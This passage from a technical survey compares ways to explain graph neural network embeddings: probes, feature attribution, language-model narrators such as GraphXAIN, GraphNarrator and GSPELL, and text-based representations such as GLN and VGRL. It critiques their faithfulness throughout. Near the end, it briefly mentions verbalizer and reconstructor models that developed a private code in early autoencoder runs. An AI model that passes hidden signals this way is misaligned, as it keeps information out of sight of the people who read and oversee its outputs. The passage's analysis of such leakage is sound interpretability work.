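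| Graph | Community match, before | Community match, after | Link prediction, before | Link prediction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| Flickr | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
| Wiki | 0.445 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

The match improved considerably on all four graphs, and link prediction got worse only on PubMed. Each score is the best over several embedding sizes, so the two scores in the same row may come from different sizes. A match of about 0.6 also leaves many links outside the matching community.

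Piaggesi and colleagues can apply DINE to finished embeddings and approximately recover the originals, whereas XM has to retrain the embeddings. This is an advantage for someone who wants to understand an existing GNN's vectors. But DINE's explanation is a set of links, and a person still has to work out what the linked papers have in common. A language model could probably do that well by reading their titles.

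### Why descriptions omit structure

A verbalizer's description is most likely to omit structural facts, because its training texts are mostly about topics. For example, a probe can recover a node's degree perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, from the summed embeddings at the start of this section. But if no training text mentions degree, even a perfectly trained verbalizer given the same embeddings would never mention it.

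Language models can learn to state structural facts about graphs. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (2026), two models with about 3 billion parameters learned to rank graphs perfectly by their highest degree. Their answers had a correlation with the true values of 0.79 to 0.99 for clustering and similar properties, and 0.77 to 0.82 for average path length and diameter. This suggests that putting such facts into words isn't the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that the models could get the same facts from a vector, because they read lists of links as text.

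Adding structure to the training texts would be easy. In *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (2026), a program computes each node's degree, betweenness, PageRank and clustering coefficient and adds them to the text that a language model reads. The same numbers could be added to a verbalizer's training texts. But a verbalizer trained on them with averaged embeddings would learn to state a degree that the vector doesn't determine, such as seven links for paper A. Probes could be used to select properties, including only those that a probe predicts well for unseen nodes, and better than a probe given only the node's topic.

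Probes can also locate the cause of an omission. Petkar and colleagues applied theirs to the graph tokens after the projector, without using the language model. If one probe recovers a node's degree from its embedding but another can't recover it from the graph tokens, the projector has probably lost it. If both recover it, the language model receives the information but omits it from the description.

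### Turning claims into probes

Unlike a description, a probe has an error rate, and if it fails, that is some evidence that the vector lacks the property, at least in a form the probe could detect. A description's omission of a property is no evidence that the vector lacks it. But somebody has to think of a property before probing for it, while a description can mention properties nobody thought to ask about.

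Probes could be used to check the claims in a description. Suppose a verbalizer describes A as "a theory paper that proves generalisation bounds, surrounded by neural network papers". This description contains three claims, and each needs its own probe, trained on other papers for which the answer is known.

The correct answers for the claim about the neighbours come from the graph. GraphSAGE gives A the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), and a probe with the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) gives the neighbours' share of neural network vocabulary exactly. The averaging GNN gives A and the mixed paper C the same vector, so every probe gives the same answer for both, although the true shares are 1 for A and 0.5 for C. If the two kinds of paper are equally common, the best prediction is 0.75, which is wrong for both. The probe's error would then show that the vector doesn't support such a specific claim.

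A probe trained on all papers could do well on the claim about generalisation bounds just by recognising theory papers, which mention such bounds more often. The probe should have to separate theory papers with these bounds from theory papers without them. If it can't, the verbalizer probably inferred this detail from the topic.

An error rate is an average over many nodes, so a good probe can still be wrong about A. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) offers a measure of uncertainty for a single node. If a probe gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ to $C$ categories, its normalized entropy is

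$$-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c,$$

which is 0 when the probe is certain and 1 when all categories are equally likely. In the earlier example in which 70 of 100 papers with the vector (0.5, 0.5) were theory papers and 30 were mixed, a well-fitted probe would give the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy would be 0.88, close to the maximum, even though the verbalizer would call every one of them a theory paper.

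Claims about rare features are the hardest to check. A S and colleagues had a probe for boron that scored above 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing, but they did not rely on it because only 92 of their 32,054 molecules contained boron, and about nine of those were in the test set. Having few labelled examples can also reverse a comparison. On Cora, Copetti and colleagues found that trained networks beat fixed averaging by 8.7 points when the probes were given one labelled paper per category, but lost by 1.9 points with twenty per category. Many of the details that make a description specific, such as the travelling salesman problem, apply to only a handful of papers in a graph, which may be too few to train a probe.

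## How do descriptions compare with feature attribution?

A probe can show that an embedding encodes a property, but not where in the graph that information came from. Feature attribution methods are designed to identify the source. Most of them explain predictions, although some explain embeddings too.

### A small subgraph that preserves a prediction

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known attribution method for GNNs. It takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and searches for a small part of the graph that leads the GNN to the same prediction. To explain a node's label, it searches only among the nodes that can affect that label, which for a two-layer GNN are those up to two edges away. The goal is

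$$\max_{G_S}\ H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S),$$

where $Y$ is the GNN's label for the node, $G_S$ is the subgraph, $X_S$ contains the features of its nodes, and $H$ measures uncertainty. $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the GNN least uncertain about the label.

Even a small neighbourhood has too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

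$$-\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\ X\big).$$

Here $y$ is the predicted label, $A$ records which nodes share an edge, $\sigma(M)$ contains the weights, and $\odot$ multiplies $A$ and $\sigma(M)$ entry by entry. A penalty on the size of the explanation pushes the weights of unneeded edges towards zero, and a second set of weights selects among the nodes' features in the same way. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low weights and returns the rest.

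Paper A, the theory paper with two neural network neighbours, has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) in the averaging GNN. Suppose again that a classifier outputs "theory" whenever the first entry exceeds 0.4, and that the GNN uses only a paper's own features when the paper has no neighbours. Removing A's neighbours then changes its embedding to (1, 0), but the classifier still outputs "theory". GNNExplainer could therefore return A alone, which explains the prediction well but omits the neighbours that supply half of the embedding.

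Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs where they knew which edges should matter. For one graph, they attached 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to a random graph of 300 nodes, and each node's label depended on its position in a house. A good explanation should consist of the edges of the house. On four graphs of this kind, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than alternatives based on gradients and attention. The test assumes that the GNN uses the houses, which is likely but not certain.

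GNNExplainer has to repeat its search for every prediction. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained a single network, PGExplainer, to choose the edges for many predictions. According to *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), PGExplainer has the same objective as GNNExplainer but takes far less time per explanation. However, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) points out that it ignores the nodes' features and treats the choice of each edge as independent of the others.

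### Attributing an embedding learned without labels

Park and Neville's rewiring method for DeepWalk needs no prediction, but recomputing all the vectors for each node is slow. They therefore developed GRAPH-wGD, which estimates the importance of a node $v$ from the finished vectors:

$$\text{score}(v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\ h(v,u)\,\left|\frac{\partial L(v,u)}{\partial w_u}\right|.$$

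$L(v,u)$ is the training loss for the linked pair $v$ and $u$, and $w_u$ is the vector of $u$. The gradient measures how strongly further training on this pair would move $w_u$. It tends to be large when the linked nodes lie far apart in the vector space, usually because they belong to different clusters. The factor $h$ lies between 1 and 2 and is higher when the move would bring $u$ closer to $v$. Nodes that connect clusters therefore get high scores.

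Park and Neville prove that, under certain assumptions, the node that matters most to a DeepWalk embedding is the one with the most links to other clusters. They then compare GRAPH-wGD's ranking of nodes with a ranking by number of links to other clusters. For DeepWalk, the rank correlation was 0.68 on a network of a few dozen karate club members, 0.39 on a graph of words from Wikipedia and 0.37 on a network of bloggers. GRAPH-wGD seems useful for finding candidates for the most important nodes, but its ranking is rough on the two larger graphs.

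The result is one ranking for the whole embedding, so it can't tell us which nodes shaped A's vector. *TACENR* (Papanikou and Pitoura, 2026) explains one vector at a time. It selects the nodes whose vectors are most and least similar to that vector, then fits a linear model that predicts the similarity from the nodes' attributes, structural properties such as degree, and closeness in the graph. The properties with the largest weights form the explanation. On Cora, once the researchers included distance in the graph, it was among the most influential properties for every embedding method they tested.

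*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (2022) presents a method that also explains embeddings without information about the task they will be used for. According to Papanikou and Pitoura, the method finds the edges that influence each dimension, and a separate explainer then scores the dimensions by their effect on a particular prediction.

### Which inputs mattered and what the result is about

Attribution identifies which inputs mattered, while a description summarizes what the resulting embedding is about. The averaging GNN shows why we can't derive either from the other. Let B again be a copy of A with two theory neighbours, and C the mixed paper with mixed neighbours. The table splits the first entry of each embedding, the theory share, into the part from the paper's own text and the part from its neighbours.

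| Paper | Embedding | Theory share from own text | Theory share from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A and C have the same embedding, so any faithful description of it fits both. But their correct attributions differ, because all of A's theory share comes from its own text and only half of C's does. B and C have the same attribution, half from the paper and half from its neighbours, but B's embedding is purely about theory and C's is half about neural networks.

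Readers can often guess a description from a feature attribution. If an explainer highlights five papers and all are about reinforcement learning, the prediction probably has something to do with that topic. But the attribution scores don't show which aspect of the papers mattered.

A verbalizer needs only the vector, so it can describe the point halfway between two films' embeddings, even though there is no input at that point to score. Attribution needs the graph and usually the model, but researchers can test it by changing the input and running the model again.

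### What fidelity measures

The usual test is fidelity, the share of nodes that keep their predicted label when the GNN receives only the explanation. If $S_v$ is the explanation for node $v$ and $\Phi$ is the GNN, this is the share of nodes for which

$$\Phi(v, S_v) = \Phi(v, G).$$

An explanation that includes the whole graph always scores 100%, so researchers also report size, the average number of nodes in an explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes that fidelity measures can favour redundant explanations, and that a graph with parts missing may be unlike anything the GNN was trained on. Random subgraphs are also a useful comparison. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), they were sometimes at least as faithful as the models' own explanations.

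*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out a further problem, which is that "removing" an edge can mean two things. Suppose we remove one of A's two neural network neighbours. If we delete the edge, the neighbour mean is still (0, 1), and A's embedding stays at (0.5, 0.5). If we keep the edge but set its message to zero, the mean becomes (0, 0.5) and the embedding becomes (0.5, 0.25), so the neighbour is relevant only by this second test.

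The researchers compared both kinds of removal on 11 combinations of a data set with a graph convolutional or attention network. In seven of them, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently depending on the kind of removal. The tasks all involved classifying whole graphs, but the scores differed because removing an edge changes the weights of the remaining edges, which also happens when these networks classify nodes.

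### GraphXAIN: narrating an explainer's output

The simplest way to combine attribution with text is to have a language model write up the scores. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) run GNNExplainer on a prediction and keep the seven most important features and a subgraph of seven nodes. They give GPT-4o these scores, the feature values and the prediction, but no embedding, and ask for a coherent story about why the GNN made that prediction.

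One of their GNNs predicts whether a basketball player earns more than the median salary, using a graph of 400 players linked by Twitter connections. For one player with the prediction "High Salary", the narrative emphasises the position of small forward and explains that its versatility often commands higher pay. However, GNNExplainer gave power forward-center the highest score, 0.615, against 0.599 for small forward. The narrative omits power forward-center, perhaps because it is hard to fit into a story about someone who plays a different position. The scores also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, so the claim that versatility led to a higher salary comes from GPT-4o.

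Another GNN predicts film ratings. According to the narrative for Fellini's *8½*, the film's low box office revenue may indicate limited commercial reach "despite possibly high artistic value". The scores show only that revenue mattered, so the remark about artistic value comes from GPT-4o.

Cedro and Martens surveyed 20 machine learning researchers and practitioners, who rated explanations from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for some of the eight questions. The p-values compare GNNExplainer with the narrative alone, after correction for multiple comparisons.

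| Question | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both together | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.004 |
| Suitable for communication | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.020 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.030 |
| Increases trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.254 |
| Gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.178 |

The narrative was significantly better on four of the eight questions, and the combination beat GNNExplainer on all eight. Nineteen of the 20 participants considered narratives a useful addition. These results are good evidence that people like the narratives, but every question was about plausibility. A participant couldn't have noticed the missing position from the narrative alone, and an invented reason can make a text more convincing. Cedro and Martens leave quantitative tests of the narratives to future work.

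### GraphNarrator: training a writer on saliency scores

*GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution scores to create training texts. Its GNN combines the text encoder BERT with a two-layer GraphSAGE. An attribution method scores each word in the text of a node and its neighbourhood by how much the word influences the predicted label. A program then arranges the neighbourhood as a document, with a section for each neighbour and subsections for that neighbour's neighbours, and writes each word's score after it. GPT-4o-mini turns this document into candidate explanations.

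Three measures decide which candidates to keep:

- The explanation should help a language model guess the important words when they have been blanked out of the document.
- It should make the GNN's predicted label easier to guess.
- It should be short compared with the document.

The researchers keep candidates that rank in the top half on all three measures, fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on them, and repeat the process with new candidates. Finally, they train Llama-3.1-8B on the best explanations. This model receives only the texts, the links and the predicted label, without any scores.

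If two GNNs predict the same label for different reasons, the final model gets the same input and cannot explain the difference. It may have learned what its own GNN generally relies on. But in an ablation on Cora, leaving out the saliency scores only lowered the score for how well the explanation covers the most important tenth of the words from 0.418 to 0.402, and the label was equally easy to infer.

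GraphNarrator did well on the automatic tests. The predicted label could be inferred from 97% of its explanations on Cora, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's. On DBLP, another citation graph, the figures were 95% and 82%. But both models had been given the label, so an explanation that only repeated it would score very well unless someone removed the label first.

Three annotators with a background in computational linguistics also rated 50 explanations per method and data set, on a scale from 1 to 7. On DBLP, GraphNarrator scored 5.4 for conveying the graph's structure and GPT-4o scored 3.6. Their scores for insight into the GNN's decision were closer, at 4.8 and 4.5. On Cora, GraphNarrator scored 4.6 for insight, lower than the 5.2 for SMV, a simpler method that uses GPT-4o to put the saliency scores into words.

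### GSPELL: asking which neighbours support the prediction

GSPELL is the only one of these three systems that gives the language model GNN embeddings. *From Nodes to Narratives* introduced it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. The researchers train a graph convolutional network to classify nodes, then project each embedding into five vectors for a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. They prompt the model with the target node's predicted label and the projected vectors of the target and the nodes around it. The model is instructed to summarize each neighbour in a sentence and decide whether it supports the label. The neighbours it judges to support the label form the explanation subgraph.

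The paper describes its prompts as a mix of embeddings and text, but in both printed examples the projected vectors take the place of a product's keywords, and no product text appears. The earlier objection that GSPELL could copy a topic from the node's text therefore doesn't apply to these prompts.

In one example, the predicted label is "Sports & Outdoors". Llama describes a neighbour as a fitness accessory, "given its mention of" the words "workout" and "stretching", but neither word is in the prompt. The vectors may have conveyed them, because the projector is trained to bring each node's vectors closer to the language model's embedding of that node's text. Llama may instead have generated them from the label. We can't check which happened because the example doesn't include the neighbour's real text.

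#### Fidelity and size

The table gives fidelity and average number of nodes on Cora, on a subset of 1,000 Amazon products, and on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science. TAGExplainer is an earlier version of GraphNarrator. The random baseline selects half of the neighbourhood. The plain language model receives the nodes' words but no embeddings.

| Method | Cora | Amazon | WikiCS |
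|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 96.5%, 17.9 nodes | 94.5%, 5.7 nodes | 99.0%, 1,931 nodes |
| PGExplainer | 82.0%, 9.0 nodes | 73.8%, 4.5 nodes | 90.6%, 296 nodes |
| TAGExplainer | 78.5%, 1.1 nodes | 65.1%, 1.0 nodes | 76.4%, 1.5 nodes |
| Target node alone | 77.5%, 1 node | 67.8%, 1 node | 72.3%, 1 node |
| Random half | 93.7%, 18.7 nodes | 91.0%, 7.3 nodes | 93.3%, 995 nodes |
| Plain language model | 94.5%, 3.3 nodes | 86.0%, 4.9 nodes | 91.4%, 21.2 nodes |
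| GSPELL | 86.5%, 2.1 nodes | 91.1%, 4.3 nodes | 86.5%, 12.8 nodes |

On Cora, a paper's own features are enough to preserve 77.5% of the predictions, so methods can differ only on the remaining 22.5%. GNNExplainer scores highest, but it is less than three points better than a random selection of about the same size. It gives every edge a weight, and the user partly determines the size of the explanation by choosing a cutoff. Limiting the explanation to two nodes would have made the comparison with GSPELL fairer.

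*From Nodes to Narratives* concludes that GSPELL offers the best trade-off between fidelity and size. The plain language model makes this doubtful on Cora, since it is eight points more faithful and needs only 1.2 more nodes. Suppose we used its explanation for a random 47% of the papers and the target alone for the rest. The average size would be 2.07 nodes, the same as GSPELL's, and fidelity would be about

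$$0.47 \times 94.5\% + 0.53 \times 77.5\% \approx 85.5\%.$$

GSPELL's 86.5% is one point higher, which is less than the node-alone baseline varies between runs. On Cora, then, the embeddings add almost nothing measurable in fidelity and size.

The embeddings look more useful on Amazon, where GSPELL beats the plain model on both measures. An ablation separates their effect from that of GSPELL's post-processing. Replacing the words with embeddings left fidelity about the same, at 85.8%, but reduced the size from 4.9 nodes to 3.2. Post-processing then raised fidelity to 91.1% and size to 4.25 nodes. The paper describes this step as deleting neighbours that Llama made up, but deletion can't make an explanation larger, so the step must involve something else. For Cora, the ablation gives identical figures for words and embeddings before post-processing, although the text reports that both measures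 fell on every data set.

The Amazon figures are also inconsistent. With 50 projected vectors per node instead of five, GSPELL's explanations shrank to an average of 1.00 nodes, with a fidelity of 82.5%. An explanation of only the target node should score the same as the node-alone baseline, which got 67.8%. Either the two experiments used different GNNs or test nodes, or they counted nodes differently. The 14.7-point gap is larger than GSPELL's lead over the plain language model.

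We can't use LIAR, a graph of political statements, speakers and topics, to choose between explainers, because every method scores 100% fidelity on it, including the target node alone. The neighbours evidently never change the GNN's prediction. The GNN is right for only 29% of the test nodes, and a GNN that gave every node the same label would also produce perfect fidelity.

#### Removing the neighbours that Llama chose

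The researchers also removed the supporting nodes and measured how much the GNN's accuracy fell. On Cora, removing GSPELL's nodes lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for the same number of random nodes, so Llama selected nodes that matter. Removing the nodes in GNNExplainer's larger explanations lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, compared with 7.8 for random nodes.

Removing the neighbours that Llama had classified as not supporting the label lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on Cora, more than removing the supporting ones. The same happened on WikiCS, where accuracy fell by 4.7 points without the non-supporting neighbours and 4.2 without the supporting ones. On Amazon, removing the supporting neighbours had the larger effect, as expected (8.2 points against 3.0). The non-supporting groups may contain more nodes, and removing random groups of the same size would show whether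 that explains the result. Without this control, Llama's classification of a neighbour as non-supporting is weak evidence that the GNN didn't rely on it.

#### What the predicted label does to faithfulness

Including the GNN's label in the prompt ensures that Llama explains the actual prediction. But agreement between the explanation and the prediction is then no longer evidence that Llama has interpreted the embeddings correctly, since it only has to find neighbours that sound related to the label. This matters most when the GNN is wrong, as it is for 16% of the test papers in Cora, because Llama can then give plausible reasons for a mistake that had a different cause.

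A simple control would be to keep the vectors but give Llama a false label. If Llama then described the same neighbours as evidence for the false label, the explanation would come from the label. Another control would be to keep the label and shuffle the vectors, much like the text-only controls for verbalizers.

*From Nodes to Narratives* argues that an explanation based only on the input and the prediction cannot be faithful, because it would stay the same if the GNN were replaced with any function that makes the same predictions for other reasons. This good argument applies to the plain language model, yet that model has higher fidelity than GSPELL on Cora. It probably selects neighbours on the same topic as the label, and these tend to preserve the prediction because most links in Cora join papers with the same label. Fidelity tests whether the selected nodes are sufficient for the prediction,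 but not whether the sentences about them are true of the GNN.

The human ratings don't test the sentences either. The raters were the paper's authors. One rated explanations for ten papers in Cora, and four rated explanations for Amazon products. They compared subgraphs from GSPELL and GNNExplainer without knowing which was which, and read the original texts of the nodes in each. Llama's summaries were not among the materials listed. GSPELL scored higher on seven of eight questions for Cora, including how convincing the explanation was (3.7 to 3.3), but lower on five for Amazon. No difference exceeded half a point on the five-point scale, and the standard deviations were mostly above one.

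### Rules that a computer can check

*GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines embeddings and text in a way that makes the claims easier to test. The method looks for nodes whose embeddings are close to those of many others with the same predicted label. For each such node, a language model compares samples from inside and outside the node's group and writes a short Python program that should return "true" only for members. The researchers run the program on other nodes and send its mistakes back to the language model until the program is accurate enough or a limit is reached. The language model then translates the code into plain language.

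A made-up detail would lower the accuracy of such a rule but has no effect on the fidelity of GSPELL's summaries. Participants in a 60-person study also preferred the texts to drawings of subgraphs. But a rule only has to agree with the GNN's predictions to be accurate. If theory papers in a graph tend to have few links, a rule about the number of links could predict a GNN's "theory" labels quite well, even if the GNN averages over each node's neighbours and never counts them.

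## Does it help to make the representation itself a text?

A verbalizer's description can misrepresent a vector because the two are separate. Two systems avoid this problem by making the node's representation a text, so there is no vector to translate. *Verbalized Graph Representation Learning* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls its system "fully interpretable". *'Hello, World!'* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the Graph Lingual Network (GLN), which imitates a GNN more closely than the first system does.

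### How GLN rewrites a node

GLN keeps the message passing of a GNN but replaces the arithmetic with a language model. Each node $i$ starts with its own text $D_i^{(0)}$, such as a title and abstract. In layer $\ell$, the language model receives the current texts of the node and its neighbours and writes a new one:

$$D_i^{(\ell)} = \text{LLM}\big(D_i^{(\ell-1)},\ \{D_j^{(\ell-1)} : j \in N(i)\}\big).$$

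The language model needs no training for this. In a citation graph, the prompt contains the target paper's description, followed by descriptions of papers that cite it or that it cites, and an instruction to refine the target's description using the others. The model may write at most two paragraphs and is instructed not to add outside facts or name specific papers. Kim and colleagues sample ten neighbours at random to keep the prompt short.

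For paper A, the theory paper with two neural network neighbours, the first prompt would contain three abstracts. The model might write that A proves generalisation bounds and that related work studies how to train neural networks. In the same layer, the model also writes new texts for A's neighbours based on their own neighbours. The second layer uses these new texts, so A's second text can reflect papers two links away, as in a two-layer GNN.

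Two more parts of the prompt imitate standard GNN techniques. Graph attention computes a weight for each neighbour, so that some count more than others. GLN instead uses a one-sentence instruction to emphasise the papers most relevant to the target. An initial residual connection feeds a node's original features into every layer, so that they aren't lost through repeated mixing. From the second layer on, GLN imitates this by including the original text of the target and of each neighbour next to the text from the previous layer.

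The final representation consists of three texts, which Kim and colleagues label "detailed", "general" and "highly general". The first is the original text, and the others come from the two layers. A language model classifies the paper using all three texts and a list of categories.

### What changes from layer to layer

Kim and colleagues examined GLN's texts for "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer. Without the two extra techniques, the first layer's text covered uses of attention in language processing, such as question answering and dialogue, while the second layer's text covered video recognition and graph-based models. With the attention sentence, the first text focused more on translation, the paper's subject. With the residual connection, the second text stayed closer to language, with sign language translation and visual question answering as examples.

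Texts for three other papers changed in similar ways. For the GraphSAGE paper, the first-layer text described extensions of GNNs, and the second-layer text described applications such as model compression and anomaly detection. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare texts for 100 papers, and its judgements agreed with their observations. GPT-4o had also written the texts in the case studies, so human judges would have been a stronger check.

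Kim and colleagues present these changes as insight into how GNNs work. There is a real parallel, since GNN embeddings also become less specific as they average over more nodes. When Xu and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from a graph's structure, they found that passing nodes through a GNN first can make the target node less distinct, even with connections meant to prevent this. But GLN's texts may instead become general because the second layer has to cover a wider range of papers in the same two paragraphs, which is easier to do with general statements.

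The texts also contain claims that the prompt doesn't clearly support. For a paper on translating one kind of image into another, GLN wrote that "subsequent research" had expanded on the paper's ideas. The prompt doesn't separate the papers that cite the target from those it cites, so the model must have inferred the order from the abstracts or from what it already knew. If a verbalizer made such a claim, it might not be in the vector at all. Here the text is the representation, so later layers will use the claim whether or not it is true.

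### Accuracy and cost

Kim and colleagues tested GLN on ogbn-arxiv, WikiCS and Book-History, which is a graph of 41,551 books that Amazon customers buy together. They had GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku write the texts, and slightly newer models from the same companies answer the questions. For classification, they sampled 1,000 nodes per graph with at least ten neighbours. For link prediction, they removed 500 edges and asked the model to pick the true neighbour from five candidates, so guessing would score 20%. The table compares GLN's scores, in percent, with those of a model that received only the node's original text.

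| Task and graph | GPT, original text | GPT, GLN | Claude, original text | Claude, GLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ogbn-arxiv | 62.3 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| Classification, Book-History | 44.7 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| Classification, WikiCS | 78.3 | 79.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Links, ogbn-arxiv | 92.8 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| Links, Book-History | 85.0 | 87.0 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| Links, WikiCS | 83.2 | 84.0 | 41.2 | 43.2 |

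GLN did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, so the rewritten texts probably help a little. Most of the individual gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The 0.2-point gain on ogbn-arxiv links, for example, amounts to one edge out of 500. Only Claude's 6.8-point gain on Book-History is clearly larger than chance would explain.

GLN's final representation includes the original text along with two generated texts, and the original text accounts for most of the accuracy. The experiment measures what the generated texts add, but it doesn't show how well they would perform on their own. Their separate performance matters because they are the part that corresponds to a GNN's embedding.

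Another baseline put ten neighbours and twenty of their neighbours into one prompt, without layers. With GPT, it beat GLN on WikiCS link prediction (85.6% against 84.0%) but fell to 64.9% on WikiCS classification. Adding only the attention sentence or only the residual connection made little difference, changing GPT's scores on ogbn-arxiv by at most half a point.

The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary GNN. Hu and colleagues' graph convolutional network scored 71.7% on ogbn-arxiv, higher than GLN with either model. But unlike GLN, that network was trained on labelled papers, and the two were tested on different papers.

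GLN is also far more expensive to run. Running two layers on all of ogbn-arxiv would require generating about 339,000 texts, each from a prompt with up to eleven papers. Kim and colleagues spent about $600 on language models for the whole study, even though they tested only samples of each graph. They report that GLN stays competitive with fewer neighbours, shorter texts or a small language model, but gets worse when the nodes' texts are noisy.

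### Category descriptions as learned parameters

The earlier system, Verbalized Graph Representation Learning (VGRL), rewrites each node only once, but it also turns what the model learns into text. It uses Llama 3.1 8B in four roles:

- The enhancer summarizes the papers that the target cites.
- The predictor receives the target's text, this summary and a description of every category, then chooses a category and gives its reasons.
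- The optimizer receives the correct category and revises the descriptions.
- The summarizer merges the revisions from a batch of eight papers into one new set of descriptions.

The process then repeats with the next batch. The descriptions serve the same role as a GNN's trained weights, and anyone can read them. For example, one contains the rule that the predictor should choose "case-based" if a paper discusses past experiences, memory-based techniques or the retrieval and adaptation of earlier cases.

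On Cora, VGRL's best configuration raised accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. But every accuracy that Ji and colleagues report is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about 40 papers. If so, the improvement means that about seven more papers were classified correctly. When the predictor received no neighbour summary, the same configuration's accuracy stayed at 67.5%.

The enhancer's prompt also includes the categories of the cited papers. Because of Cora's homophily, copying a random neighbour's category would be right about 80% of the time. VGRL's best result is not much higher, so its readable descriptions may have contributed less than the neighbours' labels did.

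#### A reason that doesn't fit the rule

Ji and colleagues publish their training logs, so readers can compare the predictor's reasons with the descriptions it was supposed to apply. One paper in the logs, "Learning from positive data", is about learning logic programs from positive examples only. The predictor wrongly called this "a key concept in genetic algorithms and evolutionary computation". The description of genetic algorithms at that step mentions mutation, crossover and selection, but not positive examples, and the paper's abstract doesn't mention genetic algorithms.

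A reader can spot this mistake quickly because everything is in words, and it would be much harder to spot in a vector. But the rule doesn't explain the mistake. The association must have come from Llama's eight billion numerical weights, which VGRL neither changes nor explains. At the same step, at least one category had no description yet, so the predictor could only have recognised papers in that category from the category's name and what it already knew.

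Ji and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the descriptions. Let $y$ be the correct category, $X$ the graph's embeddings, $\theta$ the category descriptions and $H_l$ the language model's internal embeddings of the categories. They assume that $\theta$ leaves only a small uncertainty $\epsilon$ about $H_l$, and that $H_l$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$ by a larger amount $\epsilon'$. Then

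$$H(y \mid X, \theta) \leq H(y \mid X, H_l) + H(H_l \mid \theta) = H(y \mid X) - \epsilon' + \epsilon < H(y \mid X).$$

The descriptions are therefore useful for predicting the category if they are faithful to the model's internal embeddings. But the theorem assumes this faithfulness, which is what we would want to test.

### What still needs explaining

In GLN, a person reads the same text that the next layer receives. Nothing can be lost or added between the two, so a round-trip test would be pointless.

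The step from one layer's texts to the next is still opaque. If GLN's text for A doesn't mention neural networks, the model may have treated the neighbours as irrelevant, or it may have run out of space. An ordinary graph attention network computes a weight for each neighbour, whereas GLN only has an instruction to emphasise the relevant ones. The rule against naming papers makes the text pleasant to read, but makes it harder to trace a sentence to its source. One could test a neighbour's influence by removing it and generating the text again, which is feature attribution applied to GLN. This would take several runs per neighbour, because a language model can write different texts from the same prompt.

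*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model designed to be interpretable may still reason unfaithfully, but that its transparent computations let people find the spurious steps. GLN's intermediate results are readable, but the computations that produce them are those of an ordinary language model.

#### How the predictor uses the text

The predictor may also use the text differently from how a human reader would. Researchers have studied this problem in detail in concept bottleneck models, which first convert an input into scores for concepts that people understand, such as "has wings", and then predict a label from the scores alone. A score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness, meaning that the model does use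 the score, but the human description of the score is incomplete.

Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because the first stage can learn to pass hidden signals to the second. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this for images by training a classifier separately on finished captions, so the classifier can't influence how they are written. Similarly, GLN involves no training, so its language model has no opportunity to develop a private code like the one the verbalizer and reconstructor developed in some early autoencoder runs at Anthropic.

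A language model can still get more information from ordinary words than a human reader does. GLN's text for the GraphSAGE paper includes the name "GraphSAGE". A language model that learned about the paper in training could choose the paper's category from the name alone, without using the two paragraphs around it. Replacing the name with an invented one and repeating the classification would show whether this happens.

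*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage makes a model less interpretable. In its experiments, a model with 22 activations for named concepts and 500 unnamed ones did better on the usual measures than a model without leakage. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is an accurate model, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out what a representation encodes, because any information the reader misses is part of what it encodes.

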